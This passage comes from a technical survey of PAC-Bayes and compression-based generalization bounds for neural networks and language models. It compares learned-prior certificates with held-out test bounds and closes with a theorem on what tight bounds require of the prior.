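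where r is the prior's error rate on k examples that it has never seen. That is a held-out test. The standard held-out bound of this form, the Chernoff bound, has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√k/δ), so it is always a little tighter. With 30,000 examples the difference is 5.8 nats. To beat the held-out test, the posterior has to reduce the errors on B by enough to pay for its own KL term and for these extra nats too.

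Lotfi and colleagues derived the same thing for their compression method, in which the prior favours networks that differ from the one trained on A by a short description. The method searches for the best length of description, and it tends to settle on very short ones, so that almost nothing changes after A. If nothing changes at all, the KL term contains only the cost of that search, at most ln D for a network with D weights. Putting this into McAllester's bound gives

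R ≤ r + √( (ln(Dk/δ) + 2) / (2k − 1) ),

which is Hoeffding's inequality with some extra terms. For a network with ten million weights, 10,000 examples in B and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for Hoeffding's inequality itself.

Lotfi and colleagues also checked whether published certificates had reached this point. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network on a small part of the training data and, without training it further, applied Hoeffding's inequality to its errors on the rest. The resulting bound was about as good as, or better than, earlier certificates with learned priors. The best of those was 16.7 percent, from *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. Their own certificate with a learned prior was 16.6 percent, and they say the criticism applies to it too.

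The small KL terms also suggest that training on the bound moved the posterior very little from the learned prior. The 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with the 16.7 percent certificate had a KL term of about 5 nats. By the Gaussian formula, the posterior's centre was therefore at most 3.2 prior standard deviations from the prior's centre, measured across all 13 million weights together. For comparison, a random draw from the prior lies about 3,600 standard deviations from the prior's centre.

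### Fourteen published certificates

Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on fourteen published certificates with learned priors, all from the group behind PAC-Bayes with Backprop. For each certificate, they computed the held-out bound one would get by stopping after training the prior and using B as a test set. Both bounds hold with 96.5 percent confidence. The table gives nine of the fourteen.

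| Data set and network | Examples in B | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound | Test error of the prior's central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Har | 4,119 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.79% | 2.24% | 2.02% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
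| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, prior from 70% | 18,000 | 17.6% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 50% | 30,000 | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The held-out bound was tighter in thirteen of the fourteen cases, by between 0.2 points on Mammography and 4.6 on Spambase. (CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so B should presumably hold 25,000 or 15,000 of them, not the 30,000 or 18,000 that Picard-Weibel and colleagues list. Correcting this raises the held-out bounds by less than 0.1 points.)

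A PAC-Bayes certificate can beat a held-out test only if training on the bound improves on the prior by enough to offset the penalty, as it did on Electricity, the exception. With 18,124 examples, a certificate of 22.3 percent is possible only if the posterior misclassified at most about 21 percent of B. The prior's test error was 22.1 percent, so training on the bound must have lowered the error by a percentage point or more. On most of the other data sets, there was little left to improve.

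Picard-Weibel and colleagues reconstructed the held-out bounds. Nobody had counted the prior's errors on B, so they assumed that its error rate there equalled the published test error. With samples this large, the assumption can't matter much. In other respects the comparison favours PAC-Bayes. For each image network, they used the training objective that gave the lowest certificate. They also used the Chernoff form of the held-out bound, although the exact binomial limit is slightly tighter. And the held-out network learned only from A, which is half of the data on MNIST, while someone who planned a held-out test from the start would train on far more.

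The held-out bound also applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights, which is what most people want to use, while the certificate applies to a randomized network. So the practical case for a learned prior is weak when a data set has thousands of examples to spare for testing. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call the method "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

### Very small samples

The promise of self-certified learning was always greatest where data are scarce. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, tested it there. They took four data sets of numerical features, Bioresponse, Spambase, Har and Mammography, which have between 3,751 and 11,183 examples, and deleted up to 98 percent of each at random. On what remained they compared two procedures:

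- **Held-out test:** ordinary training on 90 percent of the data, then a Chernoff or binomial bound from the other 10 percent.
- **Self-certified learning:** a prior from 50 to 80 percent of the data, whichever share gave the lowest certificate, a posterior from all of it, and a certificate from the part that the prior had not seen.

All the networks were small, with 100 units in each hidden layer. The results are averages over five runs. With the full data sets, the two procedures gave similar bounds. With at least 75 percent of the data removed, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly tighter than both held-out bounds. The difference was largest on Spambase and Bioresponse, where deleting 98 percent leaves 92 and 75 examples. The held-out bounds rose to between 70 and 80 percent, while the certificates stayed below 20 percent on Spambase and below 50 percent on Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz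 and colleagues conclude that self-certified learning already works when data are scarce.

The design puts the held-out test at a disadvantage that has little to do with PAC-Bayes. The test uses ten percent of 92 examples, or nine. Even if the network classifies all nine correctly, the binomial upper limit on its error rate at this confidence level is 31 percent. The certificate uses 20 to 50 percent of the data, or up to 46 examples. A held-out test on 46 examples would have given a limit of 20 percent with four errors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the share held out could affect their conclusions, and report similar results with 20 percent, but they did not select the best share for the held-out test as they did for the PAC-Bayes method.

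The Spambase certificate is also surprisingly low. With 46 examples in B, the kl bound can be under 20 percent only if the randomized classifier makes about one error on them, or 2 percent, even when the KL term is zero. The prior must have been nearly that accurate after training on another 46 examples. In a related experiment with the complete data set, the posterior's test error was higher, at 6.5 percent. With only five runs, the low certificate may be partly due to luck.

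Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, compared PAC-Bayes and held-out test bounds under conditions meant to make each as tight as possible. They generated artificial two-class problems with a single input variable and only 30 to 60 examples each. On 80,000 such problems, they trained one neural network to turn a data set into a prior and a posterior that minimize the expected value of the bound. They trained another to turn a data set into a classifier for a held-out test. Each method could also use the split that suited it best. This kind of optimization is impossible in ordinary practice, but it shows how tight the bounds can get in principle.

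On new problems of the same kind, the best PAC-Bayes certificates were slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound. The tightest guarantees came from the binomial held-out bound, with 40 percent of the data used for training and 60 percent for testing. The large test share probably explains most of the disagreement with Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who attribute it to differences in the data and training method. When examples are very scarce, a good held-out test needs a large share of them.

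Part of this disadvantage comes from the theory itself. Most PAC-Bayes bounds, including Catoni's and the kl bound, follow from one general theorem. Foong and colleagues also proved that no bound from this theorem can be tighter, on average, than the kl bound would be without its ln(2√n) term. When the posterior equals the prior, that hypothetical bound is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound.

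These differences are large when samples are small. For one error on 18 held-out examples, at 90 percent confidence, the binomial limit on the error rate is 20 percent and the Chernoff limit is 24 percent. The standard kl bound gives 35 percent, even with a KL term of zero.

But at the split with the tightest guarantee, the held-out test's classifiers had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes ones, because they had learned from only 12 of 30 examples. A hospital with 30 labelled scans would have to choose between a better classifier and a better guarantee. This tradeoff seems to be the strongest practical argument for PAC-Bayes in the comparison, although the evidence comes from one-dimensional problems and from priors tuned on thousands of similar tasks.

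### Keeping what the first part of the data knows

The usual split wastes some information. It gives a prior trained on ten examples the same standing as one trained on ten thousand, and the bound depends only on the size of B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way around this. They divide the data into T parts and train a chain of distributions, in which each one serves as the prior for the next. For a number γ, here one half, they write the risk of distribution number t as

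R(Qₜ) = [ R(Qₜ) − γR(Qₜ₋₁) ] + γR(Qₜ₋₁).

The bracketed term compares the new distribution with its prior, and we can bound it with PAC-Bayes, using data the prior has not seen. The remaining term is half the prior's risk. We can split that risk in the same way, and repeat until we reach Q₁. Q₁ is a posterior relative to a data-free prior, so its bound can use all the data, including the examples used to train it.

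Wu and colleagues split the MNIST images into eight parts, with 469 images for each of the first two distributions and roughly twice as many at each step after that, up to 30,000 for the last. The bound on Q₁ was 61.2 percent, but seven halvings reduce its contribution to the final result to half a percentage point. At the last step, the bracketed term contributed 7.4 points and half of the previous bound contributed 8.3, for a certificate of about 15.8 percent.

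| Method | MNIST certificate | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Learned prior | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| Learned prior, compared with a reference network | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

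The recursive method with eight parts is clearly the best of these, but all the numbers are poor for MNIST, where a learned prior had already given a certificate of 2.8 percent with a similar network. They are poor because Wu and colleagues trained every prior by minimizing a bound, which kept it close to its random starting point, whereas the earlier work trained its priors in the ordinary way. The comparison shows that recursion helps in Wu and colleagues' setup, but not that it would improve on the best certificates.

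Wu and colleagues did not compare their certificates with a held-out test, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The seventh distribution learned from only the first 30,000 images, and its test error was 9.9 percent. If it did equally well on the other 30,000, a held-out bound would be about 10.4 percent, far below their certificate of 15.8 percent. Recursion uses the data more efficiently than other PAC-Bayes methods, but it does not close the gap to a held-out test.

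### Stability as an explanation

Dziugaite and colleagues would accept most of these comparisons. They write that anyone who only wants a tight guarantee should train on most of the data and test on the small remainder. They use a learned prior because a held-out bound shows that a network generalizes but not why.

They suggest the cause is stability. If the final weights are largely predictable from part of the data, the rest of the data had little influence on them, and a network can't have overfitted examples that hardly influenced it. The KL term with a learned prior measures this predictability. Dziugaite and colleagues centred the posterior on the weights that ordinary SGD found using all the data. They centred the prior on the weights from a second run, which used only A but started from the same initial weights and used the same first batches as the main run. The more data the second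 run used, the more closely its weights matched the main run's final weights.

They also approximated the oracle prior by giving the second run fresh examples in place of B. Once A held 40 percent of the data, the fresh examples no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

Lotfi and colleagues object that such a bound leaves the learning from A unexplained, and stability does not resolve this objection. A network can be stable after A because it has stopped learning, whether it learned A's general patterns or memorized its labels. The KL term would be small either way, and only the errors on B would reveal memorization, as they would in a held-out test.

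Still, the criticism applies to some experiments more than others. In PAC-Bayes with Backprop, the posterior starts at the prior and the objective penalizes distance from it, so a small KL term mostly reflects the objective. In Dziugaite and colleagues' experiments with ordinary SGD, nothing kept the final weights near the prior, so the KL term does measure how SGD behaves. The results were less favorable, with a best MNIST bound of about 11 percent. The bounds also got looser the further SGD had reduced the training error, apparently because the last stages of training move the weights in ways that can't be predicted from A.

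The recursive bound avoids part of Lotfi and colleagues' criticism because it starts from a data-free prior and accounts for every later step. In the MNIST run with eight parts, the KL term was about 540 nats for the first distribution, 1,850 for the second and 18 for the last, so most of the movement took place within the first thousand or so images. An ordinary learned prior leaves that early learning out of the bound. However, the recursive bound's later priors are also distributions centred on earlier weights, so it measures how far the network moved at each stage but doesn't explain why those moves generalized.

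## Compression bounds: Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 onward

A certificate with a learned prior leaves most of the learning unexplained, and the data-free certificates from PAC-Bayes with Backprop were loose on MNIST and nearly useless on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues wanted a tight bound from a data-free prior, so that the penalty would cover everything the network had learned. They optimized their bound as hard as anyone before them, but they did so by shortening the trained network's description. If a network generalizes because its description is short, then tightening the bound and explaining generalization are the same task. They conclude that compression alone is "sufficient to explain many generalization properties of neural networks", which is the strongest claim so far that one bound can both certify a network's performance and explain why it generalizes.

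### The simplicity prior

Fix a programming language, and let K(h) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the classifier h and marks its own end. The simplicity prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is

P(h) = 2^−K(h) / Z,

where Z is at most 1 and makes the probabilities add up to one. Each additional bit of description halves a classifier's prior probability. No training data enter the definition, so the prior is data-free.

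Lotfi and colleagues put the whole posterior on a single network h. The KL term is then ln(1/P(h)), which is at most K(h)·ln 2, the network's description length converted from bits to nats. Nobody can compute K(h), because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every output. But any file from which a fixed program can rebuild the network gives an upper limit. If the file has l bits, then

KL ≤ l·ln 2 + 2·ln l,

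where the last term pays for marking the end of the file. A poor compression method makes the bound looser but never invalid. The bound also applies to one fixed network instead of a randomized classifier.

The compressed file can leave out anything chosen before the data arrived, such as the architecture, the decompression program and the random seed that generates the initial weights. A "simple" network is one with a short description for somebody who already has these.

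### The precursor: compressing a trained network

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, had already used a similar prior with standard compression tools. They trained a network with 431,000 weights on MNIST, then compressed it to 8.1 KB by setting all but 1.5 percent of the weights to zero and rounding the rest to a small set of values. Because the network tolerated some noise in the remaining weights, they used a noisy posterior, which saved another 1.9 KB. The resulting certificate was 46 percent.

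Zhou and colleagues compressed a network for ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, to an effective 350 KB. Their certificate bounded its error at 96.5 percent, barely below the 99.9 percent expected from guessing, but it was the first non-vacuous bound for that benchmark. They estimated that a network with 10 percent training error and 30 percent test error would get a sharp certificate if it fitted into 30 KB. The kl formula supports this estimate, giving a bound of about 33 percent for such a network.

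### Training in a random subspace

The file for a pruned network has to store the positions of the remaining weights as well as their values. Lotfi and colleagues avoid storing positions by restricting the network before training starts.

1. From a random seed, they generate initial weights θ₀ and a matrix P with D rows and d columns, where D is the number of weights and d is much smaller. They train only a vector w of d numbers and set the network's weights to θ = θ₀ + P·w. Since the seed reproduces θ₀ and P, the file needs to contain only w. (They build P from much smaller random matrices, because multiplying by a full one would be too slow.)
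2. They round each entry of w to one of a few levels, often seven, and continue training for 30 passes through the data. This training adjusts both the entries and the levels. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the algorithm passes the gradient through as if there were no rounding.
3. They encode the rounded entries with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common levels than on rare ones. If a share pₖ of the entries is at level k, the cost is about d·H bits, with H = −Σ pₖ·log₂ pₖ. Each level costs another 16 bits for its value and about log₂ d bits for its frequency.
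4. They repeat this for different values of d, numbers of levels and learning rates, and keep the network with the lowest bound. The choice depends on the data, so the file must include it. Choosing among all 720 combinations on their list would cost less than 10 bits.

A larger d lets the network fit the training data better but lengthens the file, and the search finds the best compromise for each data set.

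On MNIST, the best result came from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with d = 1,000 and seven levels. Its file is 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives roughly 2,160 nats, or 0.036 nats for each of the 60,000 training examples. The figure per example was 0.59 for the network that Zhou and colleagues compressed and about 0.10 for the data-free convolutional network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

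The resulting certificate is 11.6 percent. Lotfi and colleagues used a form of Catoni's bound that is close to the kl bound, so we can estimate the training error from the certificate. The compressed network must misclassify about 4 percent of the training images, and the description length adds the other 7.6 percentage points. An ordinary convolutional network misclassifies only about 1 percent of new MNIST images.

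| Data set | Earlier best, data-free | Subspace compression | Size of file | Pruning instead of a subspace | After pretraining on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 0.4 KB | 47.9% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 0.8 KB | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | 100% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | 99.9% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 46.3 KB | – | – |

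The earlier ImageNet figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the earlier MNIST figure comes from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Lotfi and colleagues computed the other three earlier figures with the Pérez-Ortiz method. (Their text gives 94.1 percent for their ImageNet bound, but their tables give 93.5.) Their CIFAR-10 bound is a large improvement, and the data-free certificates of 74 to 76 percent that García-Pérez and colleagues published three years later did not match it.

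The certified networks are poor classifiers, however. By the same backward calculation, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 32 percent of its training images and the ImageNet network about 73 percent. The ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues misclassified only 35 percent of its training images but had a higher error bound, because its file was more than seven times as long. Minimizing the bound here means giving up a lot of accuracy to get a shorter description.

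### Changing the data and the network

Lotfi and colleagues support their explanatory claim mostly with experiments in which they changed the data, architecture or training method and recomputed the bound.

Lotfi and co-authors trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with about 500,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network had the shorter description and the lower bound, in line with its well-known advantage on images. When they shuffled the pixels, destroying the images' spatial layout, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. The fully connected network had never used the layout, so it lost nothing. This is probably their most informative result. The two networks had the same number of weights, so a theory based on counting weights could not have predicted the reversal. It suggests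 that convolution helps because it makes good classifiers of natural images short to describe.

With randomly shuffled labels, the bound on error was 100 percent at every subspace dimension. A network trained in a small subspace could not fit the labels, and when the subspace was large enough to fit them, the compressed network took up more bits than the labels.

A counting argument shows that no compression method could have done better on random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images and far fewer short files, so almost no random labelling has a short description. Given the images, a network that fits the labels perfectly is a description of them, so it needs about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, per example. With no training errors, the kl bound is then 1 − exp(−2.3), or 90 percent, which is the error rate of guessing among ten classes. For the true labels,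 the network and its remaining errors took only 8.6 KB to describe, compared with 20.3 KB for the raw labels.

The failure on random labels is therefore weak evidence for compression in particular, because any valid bound on such labels must be about 90 percent or higher. The 8.6 KB size is more informative, since it shows that the real labels have structure a network can exploit.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared an ordinary network with one of nearly the same size that has eightfold rotational symmetry built in, so that rotating the image rotates the network's internal features accordingly. On 12,000 rotated digits, the symmetric network was more compressible and had the lower bound. On ordinary upright digits, the advantage disappeared. As with the pixels, the architecture helps when it fits the structure of the data.

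**Transfer learning.** The starting point θ₀ is a network already trained on other data, and the file describes only the change from it. On CIFAR-10, starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the bound from 58.2 to 35.1 percent. The file hardly shrank, from 1.2 to 1.0 KB, but the training error fell from about 32 to 14 percent by the backward calculation. Part of the gain may come from the architecture, because the pretrained network was larger and more modern. When the architecture stayed the same, the bound fell less, from 11.6 to 9.0 percent on MNIST and from 32.8 to 28.2 percent on Fashion-MNIST. These bounds explain why a pretrained network learns a second task easily, but they don't explain the pretraining itself.

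**Randomness in training.** Many researchers have suspected that networks generalize because of the random batches in SGD. Lotfi and colleagues replaced SGD with full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step:

| Network | SGD | Full-batch training, best of several settings |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST, pretrained on house numbers | 9.0% | 8.7% |
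| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 61.4% |

They conclude that the biases of SGD may help but are not needed to understand why networks generalize. When they repeated the computation, the bounds varied by about half a point for networks trained from scratch and a tenth of a point for pretrained ones, so the differences in the first and third rows could be noise. The other two differences exceed this variation. Full-batch training did slightly better on the pretrained network, and SGD did clearly better on the small convolutional one. The conclusion is justified for guarantees of this size, but random batches could still matter for ordinary networks, whose errors are so far below these bounds that a real effect of several points could go unnoticed.

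The bound did worst in the comparison of network sizes. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest for a network with only slightly more weights than training examples, although larger networks usually generalize better. Larger networks compressed by a greater factor, but their compressed files were still bigger, which made their bounds worse. The bound rose and then fell as the network got wider, as the test error does, only with a fixed subspace of 35,000 dimensions and wrong labels on a fifth of the images. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that a better compression method might reverse the general trend.

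### Language models, with documents as data

Language models were a natural place to look for that reversal, since larger ones are reliably better. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the cross-entropy, as for image classifiers. This creates two problems for a bound, because the tokens in a text are not independent of one another and cross-entropy has no upper limit.

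Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by treating each document as one example, with its average loss per token as the risk. For the second they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens, so that a token with model probability p gets

(1 − α)·p + α/V.

The loss then cannot exceed log₂(V/α), which is about 19 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1. A larger α lowers this limit but makes the predictions worse, so Lotfi and co-authors searched for the best value and counted the bits needed to specify it as part of the description.

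Lotfi and colleagues trained OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from scratch in a compressed form combining a random subspace with low-rank weight matrices. For the 124-million-weight version, the bound was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. Four larger versions, with up to 849 million weights, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They took this as evidence that larger models are more compressible, but the differences are tiny, and the bounds on the share of wrongly predicted tokens showed no clear trend. But they had tuned the smallest model the most, so the larger ones might have gained more from further tuning.

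These were the first non-vacuous bounds for pretraining a language model, but the compressed model they covered was too poor to be useful. It often produced ungrammatical text, and its loss on new documents was 10.5 bits per token. The same architecture reached 4.35 bits with ordinary training, but its bound was 71 bits.

### Language models, with tokens as data

A typical training set has far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count each token as an example. At each position in the training text, the model has an expected loss over the next tokens that the process generating the text could produce, given everything before that position. The difference between this expected loss and the loss on the actual token averages zero, given the same preceding text. Azuma's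 inequality extends Hoeffding's to such differences even when they are not independent, so the usual bound holds with the number of tokens in place of n.

With 9 billion or even 1.2 trillion examples, the description can be far longer. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore take publicly available models, trained in the ordinary way, and simply round their weights to a few bits each:

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on the share of wrong first guesses |
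|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.6 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 10.5 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.3 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | 4.5 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 6.4 | 58.3% |

Uniform guessing has a loss of about 15 bits. To check that their bounds reflect more than simple word statistics, Lotfi and co-authors computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from only the last few. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, and chains that used more previous tokens had worse bounds because they required storing so many statistics.

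Within each family, the larger models have looser bounds even though they perform better, because the file grows in proportion to the number of weights while the data set stays fixed. The penalty grows with the square root of the file's length, so ten times as many weights roughly triple it. The larger model's lower training loss cannot offset that increase.

The guarantee also covers only new continuations of contexts from the training text, whereas users mostly supply new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that several tokens could often come next, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by repeating what it has read. They also estimated the quantity they bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of about 98 percent with accuracy on other tasks. That makes it a sensible quantity to study, but a correlation between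 models does not extend the guarantee to new contexts.

### Bounds that improve with scale

In practice, developers train larger models on more data. For a fixed budget of computation, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked what happens to the bound along this path. They kept tokens as the examples, but used a sharper inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies. If a model has N weights, each rounded to b bits, and D training tokens, define

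C = (N/D)·b·ln 2,

the length of the file in nats per training token, leaving out a negligible term. With high probability, the expected loss is at most the training loss of the original model plus

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (the loss added by rounding),

where Σ measures the variation of the loss and √(2C) is the cost of mixing in the uniform distribution. The largest term in the earlier token bound contained √C, whereas here it contains C, which is much smaller when C is small.

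Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, which makes C about 1/9. The first term is 1.2 nats, the variation adds 0.03, the mixing adds 0.47 and the rounding adds about 0.1. Together they add 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing.

They computed the bound at four bits per weight for Pythia, a family of openly documented models, leaving out the largest, with 12 billion weights, because rounding failed. The bound fell as the models grew because the training loss, the variation and the rounding loss shrank, though the last two contribute only a fraction of a nat. The ratio N/D was the same for all the models, so C and the two largest terms, which depend on it, did not change. The title's claim that larger models "provably" generalize better is true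 of the bound's value, but most of the limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new data did not change with model size.

Finzi and colleagues argued that C itself should shrink, using prequential coding, which describes a model through its training data. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each batch of text using the model's current predictions, and then both train on that batch. The receiver ends up with the trained model, and the total number of bits sent equals the area under the training curve. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same text with the final model gives an estimate of how much the model itself has learned. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so the information per training token falls with scale. At the sizes they tested, though, the estimate was larger than the size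 of the rounded weights.

The subtraction does not correspond to any file from which one could rebuild the model, so bounds based on it are not strict guarantees. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a valid code. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a random seed that the receiver also has. A teacher trained on real data picks one for the student to train on, so that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution. The file contains only the index of each chosen candidate. If the student's distribution already matches the teacher's, any candidate will do, and recording the choice takes almost no bits.

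For compute-optimal models, the code needs about one bit per weight. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, going from four bits to one would reduce the two largest terms from about 2.0 nats to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues report that, for models with a billion weights, their bounds are tighter than four-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not worsen the model's predictions. The bounds also tighten with scale, this time because the description gets shorter relative to the data. Lotfi and colleagues had hoped for this reversal in 2022, although the guarantee now applies to the student model.

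Compression bounds also work for fine-tuning language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certified models trained with automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming and two other domains. As in transfer learning, the compressed file contains only the change from the base model. They first trained a large update, then trained a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate it. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the performance. Its guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 percent above the base model's. Such a bound can therefore show that fine-tuning taught the model something that generalizes to new problems. The bound requires that the base model does not already depend on the fine-tuning problems, which may be hard to verify if those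 problems are public.

### What the bounds imply for the uncompressed network

For images, the theorems imply almost nothing about ordinary networks. The certified networks were confined to a random subspace from the first step of training, so they are not compressed copies of ordinary ones. Grønlund and colleagues could extend a guarantee from a compressed network to its original only if the two nearly always agree, and here there is no original. The certificates do prove that networks with short descriptions can classify CIFAR-10 far better than chance. It is a plausible conjecture that ordinary training finds a more detailed version of the same simple rule. Lotfi and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of network are related, and whether networks that generalize must be compressible. Zhang and Louis object that the value of the bound depends more on the compressed networks' large training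 error than on their description length.

Popular summaries can hide the gap between certificates that use a learned prior and those that are data-free. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) summarizes the theory as expected risk being at most empirical risk plus compressibility, and cites a certificate of 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight. That certificate used a learned prior and a subspace of dimension zero, so it is in effect a held-out test. The data-free certificate, which supports the compressibility explanation, is 58.2 percent.

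The rounded language models are much closer to the originals, since rounding adds only about 0.1 nats to the loss. But the guarantee also requires mixing in the uniform distribution. In the example of Finzi and colleagues, the best weight α for that distribution is about 0.1, so the certified model would pick about one token in ten uniformly at random. Its average loss is still informative, but the text it generates would be poor.

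Evidence about ordinary networks has to come from experiments. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, then pruned them. They could remove half the weights from each network without reducing its training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on more random labels. They also proved that a training method that overfits must, on average, produce networks with long descriptions, because such networks retain information about which examples they were trained on. Overfitting therefore rules out extreme compression, but moderate compressibility is not evidence that a network generalizes.

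Other researchers look for the source of compressibility in training itself. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates it to the volume of weight settings with low loss. In its theory, compressibility depends mainly on how many directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged, rather than on how steeply the loss curves in the others. This would give the old link between flat minima and short descriptions a firmer basis. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a version of prequential coding that needs only the course of training, not a compressed copy of the network. For networks that nearly fit their training data, they prove that the resulting number limits the description length of the trained weights on average. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalization error was above 0.9. Unlike the subspace bounds, their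 result applies to the network that training produced, but the high correlation doesn't make it a tight certificate.

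## What a tight bound demands of its prior

All the tight certificates described so far used priors that already favoured good classifiers. The learned priors were centred on trained networks, and the simplicity prior of Lotfi and colleagues favours networks with short descriptions, some of which classify well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that most PAC-Bayes bounds can be tight only if the prior favours good classifiers, and they calculate how much probability it must put on them. Whether a tight bound explains generalization therefore depends largely on why the prior favours good classifiers.

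### Only the prior's distribution of risk matters

Their theorems cover every bound that depends on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, and that never decreases when either increases. McAllester's bound, Catoni's bound and the kl bound are all of this type.

Drawing classifiers at random from the prior and recording the empirical risk of each gives a distribution of risks. For example, half of the classifiers might make no errors and the other half might err on 50 percent of the sample. This distribution alone determines the lowest value the bound can reach over all possible posteriors (Theorem 1). The number of weights, the architecture and the source of the data affect that value only through their effect on this distribution.

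Suppose a prior gives each of four classifiers probability one quarter. Two of them are perfect on the sample, and the other two are wrong half the time. A posterior that puts all its probability on one perfect classifier has a KL term of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Splitting the posterior evenly between the two perfect classifiers lowers the KL term to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and keeps the empirical risk at zero.

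The general proof does the same with every level of risk. A posterior multiplies each classifier's prior probability by a factor, Q(h)/P(h). The proof replaces this factor with its average over all classifiers with the same empirical risk. This leaves the posterior's average risk unchanged, because risk is constant within each group. The KL term is the prior average of x ln x, where x is the factor. Because x ln x is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that averaging the factor within each group cannot increase the KL term. The best posterior therefore uses the same factor for classifiers with equal risk, and finding it only requires choosing the weight of each risk level.

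Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues were puzzled that their KL terms did not grow with the number of weights. This may be because the KL term of the best posterior is a divergence between two distributions over a single number, the risk, however many weights the network has. The learned priors of larger networks were also better, which left less to gain from moving the posterior away from the prior, so the KL term could even shrink. Picard-Weibel and colleagues stress that this does not explain why the larger networks' priors were better.

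The theorem also implies that a data-free prior with a good bound must favour classifiers that fit real labels over those that fit labels chosen by coin toss. If the prior's distribution of risk were the same for real and random labels, the best bound would be the same for both. A valid bound for random labels cannot be much below 50 percent, so the bound for real labels would be useless too.

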